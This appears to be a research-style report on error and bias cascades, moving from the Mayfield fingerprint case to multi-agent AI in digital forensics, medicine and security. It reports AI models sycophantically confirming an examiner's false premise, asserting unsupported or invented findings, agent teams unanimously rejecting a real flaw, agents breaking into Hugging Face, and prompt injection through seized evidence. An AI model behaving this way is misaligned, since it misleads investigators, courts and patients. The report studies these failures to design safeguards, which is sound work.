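*The bias snowball and the bias cascade effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways bias spreads. In a cascade, irrelevant information from one stage of an investigation influences a later stage. In a snowball, the bias grows as it spreads, because each influenced judgment looks like further evidence to the next person.

In the Mayfield case, Wieners knew Green's conclusion before he reviewed the match. The match then led investigators to look into Mayfield's life, and they learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they identified the print as his, but they knew it by the time the Spanish objected. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman",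 a harmless figure from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's background probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider, though the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case in an experiment, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group re-examined its old cases without the story. The story also gave the examiners reason to doubt a match, whereas Green's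 colleagues had reason to expect one.

*Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage* (Langenberg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) reports a larger experiment in which fingerprint specialists and novices checked comparisons, some of them after hearing an earlier examiner's conclusion. Hearing it made novices more likely to accept a wrong answer, but specialists who heard it became more cautious and made fewer errors than those who did not. People who know they are in a study may be warier than they are at work, so this is only limited reassurance about daily practice.

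A 2011 study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, which the Inspector General describes, supports independent checks more directly. When different participants judged the same pairs without knowing each other's answers, the second judgments exposed every false match and most of the missed matches. However, the study counted only six false matches and did not compare blind verifiers with informed ones. It shows that independent examiners seldom repeat each other's false matches, but not how much more often they do so when they know the first answer.

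### What carries over to AI agents

The order of work is the easiest part to apply to AI agents. An agent can describe a scan or a log before it receives the proposed diagnosis or verdict, and software can store that description and mark every later change. The software can also withhold the proposed answer until the description is done, because an agent cannot use information that is missing from its input, memory and tools. A human examiner cannot forget a suspect's print, but a new run of a model can start without having seen it, which would make it easy to bring in a fresh examiner after an objection. The FBI failed to bring one in when its identification was challenged in April 2004.

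The Adversary in the AIDA security team would come closer to a blind check if it described the search results before seeing the Strategist's conclusion.

Nothing suggests that AI models share the human motives in the case, such as protecting a career, pride in a match or admiration for a colleague's 35 years of experience. The outcome can still be similar, because AI teams sometimes defer to role labels and some models confirm an examiner's mistaken view. But reforms that make it easier for people to disagree, such as letting a supervisor choose the verifier, may do little for AI agents.

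Blind checking may also protect teams of AI agents less than it protects a laboratory. Two human examiners differ in eyesight, training and habits, but two copies of one model may misread the same blur in the same way even if neither sees the other's answer. A blind check by a different model would be safer, though a resemblance as close as the ten features shared by Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints could mislead that model too.

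## AI-assisted analysis of seized devices

Someone who examines a seized phone or computer mostly sees what software has extracted from it, so a software error can look like a fact about the device. Language models now help sort, interpret and write up this material. Researchers have measured several kinds of error that single models make in this work, but have barely studied how those errors spread through a team of agents.

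### From copied data to a report

The examiner first copies the device's data, a step called acquisition, and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Programs called parsers then turn the device's files and databases into readable artefacts, such as messages or browser visits. The examiner selects the relevant artefacts, arranges the dated events on a timeline and writes a report.

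In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a public copy of the data on an Android 13 phone. The parsers produced 361,058 records, of which 2,192 remained as evidence after human review. The team also defined 27 facts that a report should contain. All 388 parsers ran to the end, but the reviewers found error messages in 13 groups of output. Someone who saw only the finished tables could mistake a parser's failure for an absence of data.

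Timestamps can mislead too, because file systems record time differently. According to Microsoft's *Appendix A*, part of the specification for its file systems, NTFS (the usual system on Windows computers) stores times in UTC, while FAT (common on memory cards) stores them in local time. In a country two hours ahead of UTC, the same moment is recorded as 12:00 on the laptop and 14:00 on the card, so a timeline built without converting them would place simultaneous events two hours apart.

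*Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) describes a portable radio device whose clock loses the year if its backup battery is missing or flat. The software then moves the date forward by one day each time the device starts, so a file date in early January 1980 reflects how many times the device had started, not when the file was created.

### Where agents enter

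*A Framework for Integrated Digital Forensic Investigation Employing AutoGen AI Agents* (Wickramasekara and Scanlon, 2024) was an early plan for using agents in this process. An investigator would describe a task in ordinary language, and the system would break it into smaller tasks for four agents. The agents would use LLaMA, a general language model, and StarCoder, a model for writing code. The system was meant to save investigators time and spare them from learning complicated tools. Wickramasekara and Scanlon warned of inaccurate output, hallucinations and legal barriers, and said the system would depend heavily on precise prompts.

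Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, distinguish four roles for a model in an examination: translating requests into commands for existing tools, summarising large collections such as chat logs, interpreting what it reads, and planning and carrying out an analysis as an agent. They assume that the model works on a copy, which protects the original evidence but not the conclusions. The examiner may see parts of the case only through the model's output, and seized material may contain text that someone wrote to mislead a model.

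Testing has advanced more slowly than these designs. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) proposed a common way to test models on forensic timelines, based on an American government programme for testing forensic tools. In the related field of investigations using public information, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one system had a measured hallucination rate for its full process, which was 4% under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

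### A premise that most models confirmed

Trivedi's *When the Tool Agrees with You* (2026) concerns a test in which the error came from the examiner. Most models confirmed the mistaken premise that Windows 10 stops updating last-access times (when a file was last opened or read) by default. Becker and colleagues, who describe the test, don't report how many models took part or how often the models objected, so their account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

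Trivedi's subtitle refers to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. That may explain the result, but the models may also have treated the premise as true because it was once correct and many sources still repeat it. Microsoft (2006) announced that it had turned off last-access updates in Windows Vista to make NTFS faster. The rule changed with version 1803 of Windows 10, released in 2018. Microsoft did not add the new rule to its specification until May 2022, according to its list of corrections, *File System Algorithms* (2022).

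A researcher could test whether each model deferred to the examiner or had outdated knowledge by asking it about the Windows default in a fresh conversation, without the examiner's interpretation. If a model gave the current rule there but accepted the old one from the examiner, deference would be the more likely cause. If it gave the old rule both times, its knowledge would be out of date, and a blind check like those the FBI introduced after the Mayfield case would not correct the error.

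### What Windows 10 actually does

The premise holds for some computers, but not as a general rule. The table gives the NTFS defaults in Microsoft's current specification, which apply if nobody has changed the settings. The boot volume is the part of the disk that contains Windows.

| System | Last-access updates by default |
|---|---|
| Windows Vista to Windows 10 before version 1803 | Off |
| Windows 10 from version 1803 until version 2004, boot volume up to 128 GB | On |
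| The same versions with a larger boot volume | Off |
| Windows 10 version 2004 and later | Apparently on, whatever the size |
| Windows Server from 2008 | Off |

The fourth row is uncertain because one sentence in the specification is ambiguous. It seems to remove the size limit starting with version 2004, but it could also mean that the whole exception for small boot volumes ended then. An examiner who needs the answer for one of these versions should test it on a matching computer.

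The seized computer usually contains better evidence than any list of defaults. From version 1803, the Windows registry setting NtfsDisableLastAccessUpdate shows whether last-access updates are on and whether Windows manages them automatically. For example, the hexadecimal value 80000002 means that Windows manages the updates and has turned them on, while 80000003 means that it has turned them off. Windows reviews an automatic setting at every start, so the value on the day of the seizure may differ from the value several months earlier, especially if someone installed a new version of Windows in between.

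Reading the setting correctly isn't enough to interpret an access time. When updates are on, the time is accurate only to within an hour, and it doesn't prove that a person read the file. A Microsoft developer blog explains that opening the Summary tab in a file's properties can change its access time. When updates are off, the time can still change if someone modifies the file or moves it to another volume, according to a passage quoted in *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis* (2013).

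### How the premise could change a timeline

Access times can help establish when someone copied a file and later viewed it, as *Activation of the Last Access time stamp under Windows Vista and higher* describes. Suppose an employee copied a customer list to a laptop on 3 March and claims never to have opened it there. The laptop runs version 1809 of Windows 10 and has a 120 GB boot volume, so access time updates were on by default.

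| Last-access time on the list | Meaning if updates were on | Meaning if updates were off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Probably nobody opened it after that day | It says almost nothing about later use |
| 14 March | A person or program accessed it that day | Perhaps someone changed or moved it |

An examiner who wrongly believes that updates were off will misread both rows. In the first, the examiner discards evidence that supports the employee. In the second, the examiner may look for a change or a move and leave a possible viewing out of the timeline. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because an examiner who wrongly believes that updates were on could treat the date of 3 March as proof that the employee never opened the list.

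The premise also applies to every last-access time on the volume, so accepting a single sentence about Windows could remove thousands of entries from a timeline. A model asked to review the interpretation should request the Windows version, the boot volume size and the registry value. If these are missing, it should decline to confirm the interpretation.

Practitioners have begun to test agents on problems of this kind. *AI Can Write the Report. But Can It Validate the Evidence?* (Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment with a mobile phone case involving a misleading timestamp, which tested whether an agent would trust the forensic tools' output or examine the evidence more fully. Lyu, an analyst at a US government inspector's office, avoids broad claims about AI but considers human oversight critical.

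### A bank transfer and a missing table

The models in Trivedi's test accepted an unsupported premise, and a model can also reach a correct conclusion without support. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using the logs of AI agents that had carried out tasks in a simulated bank. Two other models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as investigators, with the logs as their evidence.

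In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number and then sent money to that account. It gave its source as "in-3". The log listed the bill under another name, "act-01.result", and only a separate table showed that both names referred to the same record. Yun and colleagues gave the investigating models the log and the agent's account of its action, sometimes with the table and sometimes without it. They withheld the user's original request in both versions. The evidence justified these answers:

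| Question | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Did the account number appear in the user's request? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Which earlier record contained the number? | The bill | The bill |
| Which of those records did the agent cite? | Cannot tell | The bill |

Sonnet answered the third question with "the bill" both times. Its answer was correct, but without the table it was a guess. Yun and colleagues use separate measures to capture the difference:

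- **Agreement with the full record** means that an answer matches everything the researchers have saved, including what they withheld from the model.
- **Grounded correctness** means that an answer is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies. If the evidence cannot settle the question, the only grounded answer is to decline to conclude.
- **Justified abstention** is a grounded answer of that second kind.
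- **An unsupported assertion** is a definite claim that goes beyond the supplied evidence, even if it happens to be true.

Sonnet's answer about the citation therefore matches the full record in both versions, but Sonnet had evidence for it only in the version with the table.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Of the 64 cases in the study, 28 could not be settled without the table. The results for the citation question in those cases were:

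| Answers in the 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, table | Luna, no table | Luna, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified abstention | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Supported definite answer | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Unsupported assertion | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported but matching the full record | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The last row is part of the row above it. Two of Luna's answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

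Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the account number or other value in question, so the unsupported answers did not come from poor searching. It treated a plausible link between a citation and a record as an established one. Four of the 26 guesses were wrong, and an investigator without the table could not tell which. With the table, anyone can look up the citation and get the same result. A correct guess is not a forensic finding, because other people, including those who want to challenge a finding, need to be able to check it against the preserved evidence.

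Investigators sometimes have to draw inferences from incomplete evidence. In the bank case, a report could properly state that the account number had appeared earlier in the bill, and that this made the bill the likely source of the citation. It would overstate the evidence if it presented this likely link as a recorded one. Even with the table, the evidence shows only which record the agent cited, not why it chose that recipient.

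Ordinary accuracy scores hide most of this problem because they measure only whether an answer agrees with the full record. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of grounded answers from 26 to 49.

Another experiment in the study suggests that an agent's own account can make a reader overconfident. When the models saw only the log of tool use, both correctly abstained on the citation question in all 64 cases. Yun and colleagues then added the agent's explanation and citations, still without the table. This made some definite answers possible, but Luna also made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet 28. The extra text let the models construct plausible answers when they should still have abstained.

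A simple program that matched text and looked up entries in the table gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. With the table, each model still got 15 of the 64 wrong. A program is the better tool for questions this mechanical. A language model might be more useful for interpreting an ambiguous message or judging a person's intentions, which the program could not do.

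Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so the results don't show how often real systems lose such links. The cases came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each model answered once per version, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Invented and altered artefacts

Das and colleagues found the same gap between facts and support in complete reports about phones. They had Gemini, Llama and Qwen each write one report on the Android 13 data and one on an older LG phone. They then divided the six reports into 612 claims and compared each claim with evidence that people had reviewed.

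Each of the three models included all 27 expected facts in its Android 13 report. But 125 of the 547 claims in those reports (23%) had no support in the approved evidence, an average of about 42 per report. An investigator would have to find these among about 140 other claims, most of which were sound. Das and colleagues tested whether the evidence supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

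The citations varied even more. Gemini gave 168 of the 189 required citations correctly, Qwen gave 145 of 189, and Llama gave none of 135, although all three found the same 27 facts. A reader who checked only for the important facts would have rated the three reports equally.

Das and colleagues used the LG phone to test whether models could leave a report empty. The reviewers had approved no reportable facts, and the models received only 65 rows of technical and background information. The models still produced 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one contradicted the evidence. Because the researchers designed this case as a stress test, it is weak evidence of how often models invent findings in ordinary investigations. The study also had only one report per model and case, too few to show which model is generally more reliable.

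Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, report a lower error rate for a narrower task. Their system extracted names, email addresses, messages and similar items from 2,000 rows of phone data. Of 42 items, 40 were correct, though with so few items the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. They also give the system a perfect score for finding all relevant evidence, but only because they assume it missed nothing. If it had missed 10 items, that score would have been 80%.

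When the system merged related items, the total fell from 42 to 26, but the two errors remained, so the error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.7%. The system then linked the merged records in a graph, where 4 of the 72 connections were false. The paper doesn't show whether the earlier errors caused the false connections.

Each item kept an identifier for the exact database row it came from, which makes it possible to check the item against the row but does not guarantee that they match. The model's instructions were to correct inconsistencies and make values readable, which allowed it to alter evidence. In the paper's example, the row contains an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro", while the extracted address begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This could be a typing error in the paper, but in a real case two missing letters could lead investigators to request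 the records of the wrong account. A program could catch the difference by comparing the extracted address with the original row.

### What could happen in a team of agents

The measured errors come from models that worked separately. Trivedi's models reviewed an examiner's interpretation, and the models in the phone studies extracted items or wrote reports. Yun and colleagues came closest to testing a handover, because their models read another agent's account, but no further agent relied on the answers. Any account of how these mistakes would spread through a forensic team is therefore an inference.

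The examiner's premise about access times could plausibly spread from one agent to another. Suppose one agent accepts it and notes that access times on the laptop are unreliable. A second agent leaves them out of the timeline, and a third writes that there is no evidence of when anyone opened the customer list. That statement matches the timeline, but the premise about Windows no longer appears. A reviewing agent given only the timeline and the report would find them consistent. The wrong figures in the financial chain spread in much the same way, which makes this kind of spread credible, but nobody has measured how often it would occur with forensic evidence.

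Adding a second model might not help. Without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct answer in 11 cases, though neither had evidence for the link. A team that counted votes would have recorded each case as a confirmed finding.

A team could also stop some of these errors. Before one agent built the timeline, another with access to the registry could find that updates were on, and a program could reject any citation that did not lead to a real record. Both checks would need the original data or a preserved link to it.

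## Safeguards that medicine, security and forensics each need

Keeping a link to the original data would help in all three fields, because a program could then compare a reported laboratory value, log entry or file time with the source. The fields differ in what should happen when that comparison fails or there isn't enough evidence. A security agent can pass the alert to an analyst, which takes the analyst's time. A forensic agent can decline to draw a conclusion. A hospital can't always wait for certainty, because the patient may get worse.

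### The threshold for acting on a suspicion

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a suspected problem is real. Acting on a false suspicion costs C_FP (the cost of a false positive, or false alarm), and failing to act on a real problem costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative, or miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

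*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The costs below are invented, and only their ratio within each row matters.

| Field | Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Escalate an alert | 1 | 499 | 0.2% |
| Medicine | Treat a patient for high potassium | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Forensics | Report that a suspect opened a file | 95 | 5 | 95% |

In security, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss may leave an intruder in the network, so escalation is the safer default. But the formula treats analysts' time as unlimited. If the queue is full, each extra alert displaces another. If the displaced alert has a 1% chance of being an attack, the loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to about 6, and the escalation threshold rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

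In forensics, a false finding can put an innocent person in prison, while omitting a true one weakens a case that may have other evidence. The opposite finding, that nobody opened the file, can also be false and harmful, so it needs its own threshold. With the same costs, an examiner should report it only if the probability that someone opened the file is below 5%. Between 5% and 95%, the examiner should abstain. Even a high probability isn't enough if nobody else can check the finding, as in the bank transfer case.

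In medicine, acting when it isn't needed and failing to act when it is often cause similar harm, so neither action nor inaction is a safe default. A small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets a similar threshold for an agent that can either act alone or ask a person. If a wrong action costs *R* times as much as the person's time, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/*R*, which is 95% for *R* = 20. The paper also proves that an agent's expected cost rises the more it misjudges its own accuracy. For example, with *R* = 20, an agent that believes it is right 97% of the time but is right only 85% of the time would act alone, at an average cost of 0.15 × 20 = 3 units per decision, compared with 1 unit for asking.

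A misreading by another agent causes this kind of misjudgment. An agent that receives a false laboratory value may correctly judge that the value calls for treatment, and its confidence will be high. The threshold works only if the estimate includes the chance that the value is wrong, so the source has to be checked before the decision.

### Medicine: a potassium value of 2.9 read as 5.9

In this constructed example, three agents work in a hospital. The first extracts results from a scanned laboratory report, the second interprets them, and the third drafts orders for a doctor to sign. The report gives the patient's blood potassium as 2.9 millimoles per litre, but the first agent reads it as 5.9. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0, so the misreading turns a low result into a high one.

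The interpreting agent warns of high potassium, so the ordering agent proposes stopping the patient's potassium supplement and giving a drug that lowers potassium. Both steps could worsen the real problem, low potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm when severe. Yet both are reasonable responses to a value of 5.9, so a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would find no fault.

Before the interpreting agent receives the value, a program should check the number, unit, patient and sampling time against the laboratory's own record. This catches the error, which a test for impossible values would miss because both the correct and the misread numbers occur in real patients. If the hospital has only the scanned page, a nurse or a different model should read the number from the page without seeing the first reading. The doctor should also be able to open the original result from the order.

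The record should contain the value as printed, a link to the report, the agent or person who read it, and every order that relied on it. If the orders aren't listed, someone could correct the value while an order based on it stayed active.

The software should hold the order while two readings disagree, but it must not delay the patient's care. The invented costs from the table show when a check is worth the delay. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the potassium is high. Treating immediately has an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 = 4. Opening the original result takes a minute and might add 0.1 in risk, so it is worthwhile, but a new blood test that takes an hour and has a cost of 10 is not.

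If the two readings then disagree and seem equally likely, treating has an expected loss of 20 and not treating has an expected loss of 30, so the new test, which adds a loss of 10, is now worth doing. If the patient is unstable, a doctor may have to act on an examination and a heart tracing before the test result arrives.

### Security: a log time read in the wrong time zone

In another constructed example, an intruder logs in to a company's server in Berlin at 14:05 in summer, when Berlin is two hours ahead of UTC. The log records the login at 12:05 UTC, but the alert shows the local time without naming the time zone. An investigating agent assumes this time is UTC and searches the log from 13:50 to 14:20 UTC, nearly two hours too late. It finds no records and reports "no related activity". A coordinating agent reads this and dismisses the alert.

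The alert provides a way to check the investigating agent's search. The login that raised the alert is in the server's log, so a search of that log for logins at the right time must return at least that entry. If the result is empty, the search was faulty. A program can check for empty results after every search and withhold them from the coordinating agent until the investigating agent has repeated the search correctly.

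A search can pass this test and still be too narrow, like the one that misled the AIDA team. So the program should also require a wider search, such as one for all activity from the same network address, before anyone can dismiss the alert.

The record should contain the original timestamp and its time zone, the converted time, the exact search, the period it covered and the number of results. The coordinating agent should receive the same details. "No other login to this server from 11:50 to 12:20 UTC" is better than "no related activity", which could be read as covering other times and machines.

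The agents should not dismiss the alert until a valid search has covered the right period. If they can't complete such a search within a fixed number of attempts, the alert should go to an analyst with the failed searches attached.

### Forensics: a file time taken as proof of use

In the last constructed example, the error is an unsupported inference, not a misread number. A seized laptop shows that a price list was last accessed at 02:14 on 14 March, but not who or what accessed it. One agent copies this time into a timeline. Another writes that the suspect opened the price list at 02:14, and a third cites this as evidence that the suspect was at the computer that night.

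The error is inferring from a file access that a person opened the file. A backup program or virus scanner might have read it while nobody was using the laptop. Comparing the access time with the original data would not reveal this error, because the time is correct.

The examiner has to ask what else could have produced the access time, and then look for a different kind of trace, such as the file's name in a program's list of recently opened documents or a record that someone unlocked the screen shortly before 02:14. Evidence that a scheduled backup began at 02:10 would suggest instead that the backup accessed the file. Two forensic tools that display the same access time provide only one trace, because both read it from the same place.

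The record should contain the raw time, the tool and its version, the laptop's setting for access times, and the other explanations the examiner considered. If no separate trace points to a person, the agents must report only that the file system records an access at 02:14 and that the evidence does not show who or what caused it. The agent that writes the report should receive both parts of that statement, since leaving out the second could recreate the false finding.

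### The safeguards by field

| | Medicine | Security | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructed error** | Potassium of 2.9 read as 5.9 | Local time searched as UTC | Access time taken as proof that a person opened a file |
| **Check that would catch it** | Compare the value with the laboratory's record | Test whether the search finds the event behind the alert | Look for a separate trace of a person's activity |
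| **Who performs it** | A program, then the doctor who signs the order | A program, then an analyst if the search keeps failing | The examiner |
| **What to record** | Original value, its reader, and orders that relied on it | Time zone, search, period covered and number of results | Raw time, tool, settings and other explanations |
| **When work must stop** | Before the order, if readings disagree | Before dismissal, if no valid search covers the event | Before a claim about a person, if no separate trace supports it |
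| **If doubt remains** | A doctor weighs the risks of treating and waiting | Escalate the alert | Abstain |

In all three examples, a correction has to reach every agent that used the false statement. Li and colleagues propose a system that would support this by storing an agent's working conclusions, with the evidence for each, separately from its text. A filter limits or rejects changes that have little evidence. They warn that a system may store an early error as an assumption, which can later look like independent support for the same error. In the hospital, the ordering agent might find "high potassium" in the patient's summary and take it as confirmation of the 5.9. Li and colleagues describe only a design and do not show how many such errors the filter would catch.

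### When a person's review is independent

Many safeguards end with a human reviewer, but a person can repeat an AI team's mistake as easily as another agent can. A doctor who reads only the summary "potassium 5.9, treat for high potassium" has no more evidence than the agent that wrote it, so a doctor who signs the order takes responsibility for it without independently checking the agent's interpretation.

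The reviewer must read the original source first, as the FBI's blind verifiers did, for the check to be independent. The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to overrule the agents. Suppose 5% of extracted laboratory values are wrong. A nurse who reads every value in the original reports and catches 90% of the errors would leave 0.5% of the values wrong. A nurse who reads only the summaries and notices the fifth of errors that look odd would leave 4% of the values wrong.

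It is hard to predict how often people catch a wrong answer in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which AI recommendations without clear reasons led clinicians to endorse flawed reasoning. In one experiment, clinicians agreed with almost every suspected scribe error they were shown. In another, fingerprint specialists became more cautious after hearing an earlier examiner's conclusion. Neither experiment tested people on the answers of an agent team, so they don't show how well a doctor or analyst would supervise one.

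*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) documents a few real cases from the search for software security flaws, in which AI agents try to refute each suspected flaw before a person sees it. In three cases, the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong finding. In another, they unanimously rejected a genuine flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, and the finding survived only because the human supervisor overruled them. The paper concludes that adversarial review catches errors in reasoning but not errors about how the software actually behaves. Adversarial review has the same limit in the potassium example, because agents cannot discover that the value in the report is 2.9 by arguing further about 5.9.

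The number of cases a person has to review also matters. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a guard program scores the risk of an agent's actions and sends those above a threshold to a person. The test set contained 125 actions, including 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 12 that looked dangerous but were harmless. A lower threshold stops more dangerous actions but also sends the person more harmless ones. The paper simulates a reviewer who tires under this load, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how quickly real people tire.

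Beyond some point, escalating more alerts makes the whole system less safe, because analysts recognise a smaller share of the attacks in them. Suppose analysts recognise 95% of the attacks in their alerts when they receive 50 alerts a day, but only 65% when they receive 200. If the agents escalate 50 alerts that include 9 of the day's 10 attacks, the analysts will recognise about 8.6 attacks. If the agents escalate 200 alerts that include all 10, the analysts will recognise only 6.5.

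Reducing false alarms can therefore protect patients as well as save time. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes this argument for software that looks for signs of self-harm. On 161 test items, a single agent wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. The best team of agents lowered that rate by 40%, while overall accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 76.8%. The test had so few safe items that the single agent's true rate could lie anywhere from 7.9% to 29.4%, so the improvement may be due to chance.

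An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the reports they check. The FBI found decoy fingerprints too slow to make, but a program can easily change one number in a copy of an agent's report. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 92%. The organisation could also compare reviewers who see the source first with reviewers who see the AI's answer first, to learn whether the order helps them catch errors. A hospital would have to run these tests on copies so that no planted error could affect a patient's treatment.

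### US and EU rules on clinical software

US law regulates some clinical software as a medical device and exempts the rest. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the page on which the US Food and Drug Administration publishes its current guidance, the exemption comes from a law of December 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

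- It does not process or analyse medical images or certain medical signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

A team that interprets brain scans fails the first condition. The potassium team is a harder case. The CITI Program explains that a laboratory result can count as ordinary medical information if the software uses it in line with the test's approved labelling. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not allow an independent review. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", and some abnormal potassium levels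 need rapid treatment.

In its guidance on the third condition, the 2026 revision also removed a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* expects this to let clinicians use software in more ways without it counting as a device. The guidance is now more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. However, the National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one is appropriate. A team's agreement would be poor evidence of this, as the agents' shared diagnosis of galactosaemia showed.

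The condition about independent review is the most relevant to spreading errors, but it leaves a gap when several agents contribute. If the software shows only the last agent's reasons, a doctor can review the argument for treating high potassium without seeing the misread report. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not cover, so developers get no specific instructions from it on whether the basis for a recommendation includes what earlier agents passed on.

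The EU's approach depends more on the possible harm. Its Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which normally requires outside assessment. Software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm belongs in the highest class. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to log events automatically. The people who oversee these systems must be able to override them and be aware of automation bias. These duties will apply to medical devices no earlier than August 2027. They concern the system as a whole, so a developer could log every event and still fail to show which agent first misread a value.

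### Official guidance on agents in security

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is non-binding joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, an agent produces a hallucinated output after a partial failure, and later agents accept it as true.

Several of its recommendations would help in the time-zone example. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and they should show where the key parts of their answers came from. The system should log all exchanges between agents, and agents should not be able to change the logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agents, should decide when a person must approve an action.

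The guidance on human approval fits alert triage less well. It recommends approval when an error would be serious, such as when resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. These examples don't include dismissing an alert, which seems minor because it changes nothing on the network but can leave an intruder undisturbed. A security team that follows the guidance should therefore decide whether a dismissal needs approval based on the harm a missed attack could do.

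The agencies also recommend that redundant agents validate each other's outputs and that several agents approve moderate-risk actions. Neither recommendation requires the agents to use different models or to search the logs separately. Three copies of one model that all read "no related activity" could approve the dismissal without adding any evidence. The agencies' advice to confirm critical points against multiple sources is stronger, as long as those sources don't all repeat the same agent's report.

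The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that interactions between agents can make a system harder to supervise, and advised organisations to ensure that people can review, halt and, where necessary, reverse agents' actions. To reverse a dismissal, a team must reopen the alert and find every later alert that an agent dismissed because of the first decision, so it must still have the logs. This is harder when agents from different organisations work together, as in the framework by Reid and colleagues, because each organisation may hold only part of the log.

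### Forensic standards and proposed Rule 707

Many forensic laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Its 2017 edition requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under similar conditions. If anyone changes a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note the date, the change and the person responsible. These rules would preserve the raw access time in the constructed example. But they assume a person makes each change, so the laboratory has to decide in advance which examiner is responsible if an agent rewrites "the file was accessed" as "the suspect opened the file".

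In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that are reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output.

The proposal is not in force and may never be. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the committee revised the text in May but chose to consult technical experts before taking it further. At the resulting panels on 15 October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November,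 officials were moving towards shelving the project, as Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if work resumes, the rule is years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years.

People disagree about whether courts need the rule. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association consider the problem urgent, especially in criminal cases, while others see no problem yet. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule's original version might have imposed stricter standards on familiar evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of technical experts could disadvantage people with little money.

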